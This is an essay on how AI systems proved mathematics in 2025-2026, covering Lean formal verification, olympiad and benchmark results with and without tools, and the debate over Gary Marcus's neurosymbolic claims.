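By 2026, AI systems were proving new theorems as well as solving contest problems, and their use of Lean varied widely. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog.

The next day, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, asked whether the model had written each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or had worked iteratively. He thought the system might be a real step towards AGI, or might just be "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" in a field where software can check the results. He also complained that nobody knew the failure rate, though a rough estimate is possible. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated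 math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group is one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems.

His question about Lean is only partly answered. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it will add more Lean versions "as we obtain them", but it doesn't say whether Lean guided the search. More than half the papers had no Lean code when they came out. Of the 290 theorems that did, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. The model therefore doesn't seem to work like AlphaProof, which has no proof until Lean accepts one. It may still have used Lean to test parts of an argument, or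 learned from Lean's checks during training.

The order of events is clearer for the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on October 18 and put it into Lean the next day. The company announced the proof a week later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Lean was therefore checking a proof that already existed, though Lean may again have played some part in the models' training.

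Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is an even simpler case, because people had already proved the theorem in the 1990s. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the company's model followed a published account from 1995. Individual mathematicians also use AI to formalise their own work. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) describes using AI to verify research papers in Lean.

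Lean did help find proofs in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026). The study's simplest system alternates between a language model writing proofs in Lean and Lean checking them. A more elaborate agent solved nine of 353 open problems from the collection named after Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. The simpler system solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones. This use of Lean is much closer to what Marcus means by a hybrid, although the model might have found some of these proofs without it.

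A Lean check can also cover less than a paper claims. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the Lean proof covers one such space, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which the Lean proof does not cover.

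The kernel also doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Checking a statement's meaning used to require reading only a few lines on top of Mathlib, which experts had already reviewed, but that is changing. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most intricate definitions.

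This weakens the case for hand-written expertise more than the case for symbolic checking. Gaps in Mathlib kept AlphaProof out of olympiad geometry in 2024, but AI can now write much of the missing mathematics. Lean's kernel still has to check the proofs, and people still have to check that the definitions are the right ones.

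## Language models that solve problems with and without tools

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 finished one point short of gold at the 2024 olympiad. A year later, two language models reached the gold standard by writing their proofs in ordinary language. One was an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think, which spends extra time reasoning before it answers, and the other was an experimental OpenAI model. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42.

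### What the 2025 models could use

These results count against the claim that a symbolic component is necessary, but how much depends on what software the models could call. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that Gemini worked "end-to-end in natural language", producing a finished proof from the official problem text within the time limit, so nobody had to translate anything into Lean. Google did train the model further on theorem-proving data, give it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and add general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. The model could also follow several lines of thought at once and combine them.

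Luong and Lockhart don't say whether Gemini could run code, and the olympiad's officials certified its answers but not the system that produced them. Google's result is therefore good evidence that a model could solve olympiad problems without Lean, but weaker evidence that it could do so without any symbolic software.

OpenAI was more explicit about tool use. Its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without the internet or other tools, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The company released its own results without having officially entered the contest. It had also declined to take part in a Lean version because it wanted to focus on reasoning in natural language, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown explained in remarks quoted in Simon Willison's blog post on the Gemini result.

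Two other systems attempted the same problems in Lean: Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, and Seed-Prover, from TikTok's owner ByteDance. Each proved five of the six, although Seed-Prover finished one of its proofs after the contest. Both used a separate engine for the geometry problem. A program could check the formal systems' proofs, but these systems didn't solve more problems. AlphaGeometry2's language models had never produced a complete proof without their engine, whereas OpenAI's model solved an olympiad geometry problem without one.

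Even systems that work in Lean may not need a geometry engine for much longer. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam contest in Lean that December, eight of them within the exam time. One problem involved a circumcentre, the centre of the circle through a triangle's corners. *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that a geometry engine "Is Not A Must-Have". One problem is limited evidence for that conclusion, but it fits the olympiad results.

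### Full marks in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the cleanest test so far. Anthropic asked the model for a rigorous proof of each problem from the July 2026 olympiad, without tools or a harness (software that organises a model's work, for example by having it check and revise drafts). The model wrote four independent solutions to each problem. A panel of three language models judged all 24 correct, and human experts then gave full marks to the six they graded, one per problem. This gave the model a score of 42, and the cut-off for gold was 29.

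The human grading matters because two of the three models on the panel were Anthropic's own. Memorisation is unlikely, because the model's training data ended in May. Attempts that ran out of space had to start again with less thinking, a small complication that affected one of the solutions.

Among the official entrants, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (the Chinese social media company RedNote) both reported perfect scores. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got one, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished, had to submit within a time limit, and couldn't intervene while their systems worked.

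RedNote's system did use tools. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) describes a harness that generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. RedNote's AI studio hadn't published its promised technical report by mid-August, so it's unclear whether those tools were symbolic software or something else, such as other language models.

Opus 5 got the same score without any of this, so a model doesn't need a symbolic component while it is solving problems, at least olympiad ones. But symbolic software may have contributed to its training, as the deduction engine did for AlphaGeometry. Marcus suspects that most modern models learn partly from the output of symbolic rules, and companies disclose little about this. Anthropic mentions synthetic data generated by other models but doesn't describe how those models produced it.

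### How a model uses a tool

A language model only produces text, so other software has to act on what it writes. When the model writes a block of code and marks it as a tool call, the software pauses the model and sends the code to an interpreter, a program that runs it exactly as written. The software then adds the output to the model's text. The model reads the result and continues, perhaps by correcting a bug and trying again.

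Suppose the question is how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 10. The model could write:

```
count = 0
for n in range(100, 1000):
    if sum(int(d) for d in str(n)) == 10:
        count = count + 1
print(count)
```

The interpreter checks all 900 numbers and prints 54. The model could also have found this answer without a tool. If the first digit is 1, the other two must add up to 9, which can happen in ten ways. If it is 2, there are nine ways, and so on down to two ways when it is 9. The total is 10 + 9 + … + 2 = 54.

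No such pattern helps count the primes among those 54 numbers. The program needs only one more condition to find that there are 12, while a model without tools has to test the candidates one by one. Neither program is an olympiad proof, but a correct count can suggest what to prove.

Models learn when to do this by trial and error. During training, a model attempts many problems with the interpreter available. Attempts that reach the right answer earn a reward, which makes the choices that led there, including the decision to write a program, more likely in future. As with Lean, no gradient has to pass through the interpreter, so LeCun's objection is weak here. *Grok 4* (2025), from Elon Musk's company xAI, describes how the model of that name learned through this kind of training to use a code interpreter and choose its own web searches.

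### Marcus's case from o3 and Grok 4

Marcus thinks tool use settles the old argument over symbolic components in his favour. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) argues that OpenAI quietly adopted the hybrid approach in 2023, when it let its language models call a Python interpreter. Hinton had said in 2018 that recent progress came from absorbing data, "not from people putting programs inside", but Marcus replies that an interpreter is such a program.

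In one of his examples, ChatGPT, apparently working without the interpreter, produced a five-by-five crossword grid and reported that the fourth word down was REACT, when the letters in that column spelled RCRCT. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which could write code, built valid grids quickly. He also cites an Apple study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of rings between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger ring on a smaller one. Models that weren't allowed to write code failed at around eight rings. Another group got much better results by letting models such as o3 use code.

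The puzzle shows why exact execution can matter. Eight rings take at least 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves, and errors accumulate as they do in a long proof. A network that gets each move right 99% of the time would finish without error only about 8% of the time, though at 99.99% this rises to about 97%. An interpreter running a correct program doesn't accumulate such errors.

Marcus considers a chart from the launch of Grok 4 the decisive evidence. It shows results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that cover dozens of subjects and are hard even for specialists. Grok 4 answered 25.4% correctly without tools and 38.6% with them, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. Marcus concludes from the chart that adding symbolic tools helps dramatically and that scaling up the network alone was running into diminishing returns.

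But the tools in that test were Python and the internet. A model can raise its score by looking up an obscure fact, which involves no symbolic reasoning. The chart doesn't separate the two tools' effects, so it doesn't show how much Python contributed.

Marcus also points to a gain on a mathematics competition. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* objects that two of the contests in xAI's charts, AIME and HMMT, shouldn't have had a Python setting, because people are supposed to take them by hand. A program that tries every case can answer some questions without the insight they were written to test. The gain is still real for someone who just wants the answer, but it is weaker evidence of reasoning.

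### What tools add now

Anthropic ran the same exam on its 2026 models, with and without tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5% | 63.9% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 |

Tools still help, but the 2026 models do better without them than Grok 4 did with them. That undermines Marcus's reading of the chart as evidence of a ceiling. It doesn't show that scale alone made the difference, since training methods changed too. The two companies also ran their tests differently, so the smaller gain from tools is only suggestive.

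Anthropic's tools again included web search as well as code. To prevent cheating, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked answers wrong if the model seemed to have taken them from such sources. These precautions make the scores more trustworthy but don't isolate the interpreter's contribution.

A comparison on ArxivMath comes closer to a controlled experiment on mathematics. This benchmark takes questions with definite answers from recent research papers. Anthropic ran Opus 5 on the 49 questions from June 2026, which were too recent to have been in the training data, four times with tools and four times without. It scored 91.3% with tools and 90.8% without, a difference of one correct answer out of 196 attempts in each setting.

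A model that already answers nine in ten questions correctly has little room to improve, and research questions of this sort may not require much calculation. Still, the gain from tools is far smaller than the dramatic improvement Marcus described a year earlier. Tools probably matter most for long mechanical tasks like the Tower of Hanoi, where a model can state the procedure and only has to carry it out without error.

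### Is this what anyone was arguing about?

Even if tools always helped, it's debatable what that would show about symbolic components. AlphaGeometry's rules contain knowledge of geometry, the kind of built-in knowledge Sutton objects to, but a Python interpreter contains nothing about olympiad problems or crosswords. In the counting example, Python did the arithmetic, but the method of going through every number came from the network, which also wrote the program. An interpreter therefore looks more like a way for a network to use additional computation.

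In *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, the commenter ACCount36 puts the objection more rudely. If giving a language model Python is a win for Marcus's side, ACCount36 writes, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022, and the essay "looks like a surrender". Another commenter suspects a motte and bailey, where a person makes a bold claim and retreats to a much safer one when challenged. The bold claim would be that neural networks need hand-built reasoning, and the safe one that computers are useful to them.

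Marcus can reasonably answer the charge of surrender by pointing to his 2018 paper, which said that deep learning shouldn't be abandoned and compared it to a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches. In a May 2026 post on X, he called the AI companies' use of such tools "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for thirty years (Marcus, 2026). Another commenter in the Hacker News thread defends him on similar grounds, saying the essay is about how consistently the leaders of the field had dismissed the idea.

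Marcus can also cite François Chollet, a machine learning researcher who considers it obvious that a language model with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic. Chollet calls the interpreter "a symbolic system of enormous complexity". The interpreter may contain no knowledge of the subject, but Python programs usually draw on libraries that other people wrote, and some of these contain a great deal of expertise, much as Mathlib does in Lean. In one of Marcus's examples, o3 imports a library for drawing images so that it can lay out sixty pieces of fruit in a grid.

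So Marcus has a fair point against Hinton, who did scoff at putting programs inside these systems. His point against Sutton is much weaker, because the improvement came from training networks to write programs and hardly at all from people encoding their knowledge of each subject. Marcus also says in the o3 essay that adding an interpreter to a language model has value but may not lead to AGI. He thinks much closer integration will be needed, and notes that o3 made up facts more often than its predecessor o1 despite having better tools.

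### Reasoning in words

Marcus could also be partly right for a reason that doesn't depend on tools. A written proof is full of symbols. It might begin "let n be any whole number", rearrange an equation containing n, and split the argument into an even case and an odd case. The conclusion then holds for infinitely many numbers, nearly all of which the model has never seen. Marcus has called this kind of operation on variables indispensable since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*.

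When Opus 5 writes such a proof without tools, nobody has programmed the rules it follows. The network picks each word or symbol using weights learned in training, and it can get a step wrong in a way that Lean's kernel can't. It seems fair to call this learned symbol manipulation, at least as a description of the text. But we can't tell from a correct proof whether anything inside the network resembles a variable.

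In 2022, LeCun and Browning raised the possibility that a network could learn to manipulate symbols without a ready-made module. Networks now appear to do this for olympiad proofs. That supports Marcus's view that reasoning needs symbols, but it undercuts the inference that engineers have to build the machinery for manipulating them.

Marcus sometimes uses the term even more broadly. In the o3 essay, he counts trying several solutions and aggregating the results as techniques borrowed from symbolic AI. By that standard, Gemini Deep Think, which combines parallel lines of thought, might be a hybrid even if it had no access to code. Opus 5 is a better test because it had no harness to organise the attempts.

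### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

A hybrid can still have a large advantage outside mathematics. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a 2026 study by Timothy Duggan, Pierrick Lorang, Hong Lu and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University. They had robot-control systems solve a version of the Tower of Hanoi with blocks, comparing a hybrid with two vision-language-action models, which are related to language models and turn images and instructions into movements. The hybrid used neural networks to recognize patterns and a symbolic planner to work out the sequence of moves.

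With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the better of the two learned models. With four blocks, which the systems had not seen before, the hybrid still succeeded 78% of the time, while both learned models failed to complete the task. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

The extra moves needed with four blocks probably don't fully explain the learned models' failure. The standard puzzle takes seven moves with three blocks and fifteen with four. If every move carried the same independent risk of error, a system that succeeded 34% of the time with three blocks should succeed about 10% of the time with four. By the same calculation, the hybrid should have succeeded about 90% of the time, but it achieved 78%. A planner with the right rules doesn't get worse at Hanoi when there are more blocks, so the hybrid's extra failures may have come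 from recognising or handling the blocks.

The task suits the hybrid unusually well because Hanoi has a few exact rules and a known solution. A robot clearing a kitchen table has to handle objects and goals that are much harder to put into symbols. Marcus notes that the hybrid was purpose-built and says he would prefer a general system that can work out what each situation requires. A general model that writes its own planning program, as o3 writes its own Python, would be closer to that. It would also be a tougher comparison for the hybrid than a network that has to produce every movement directly.
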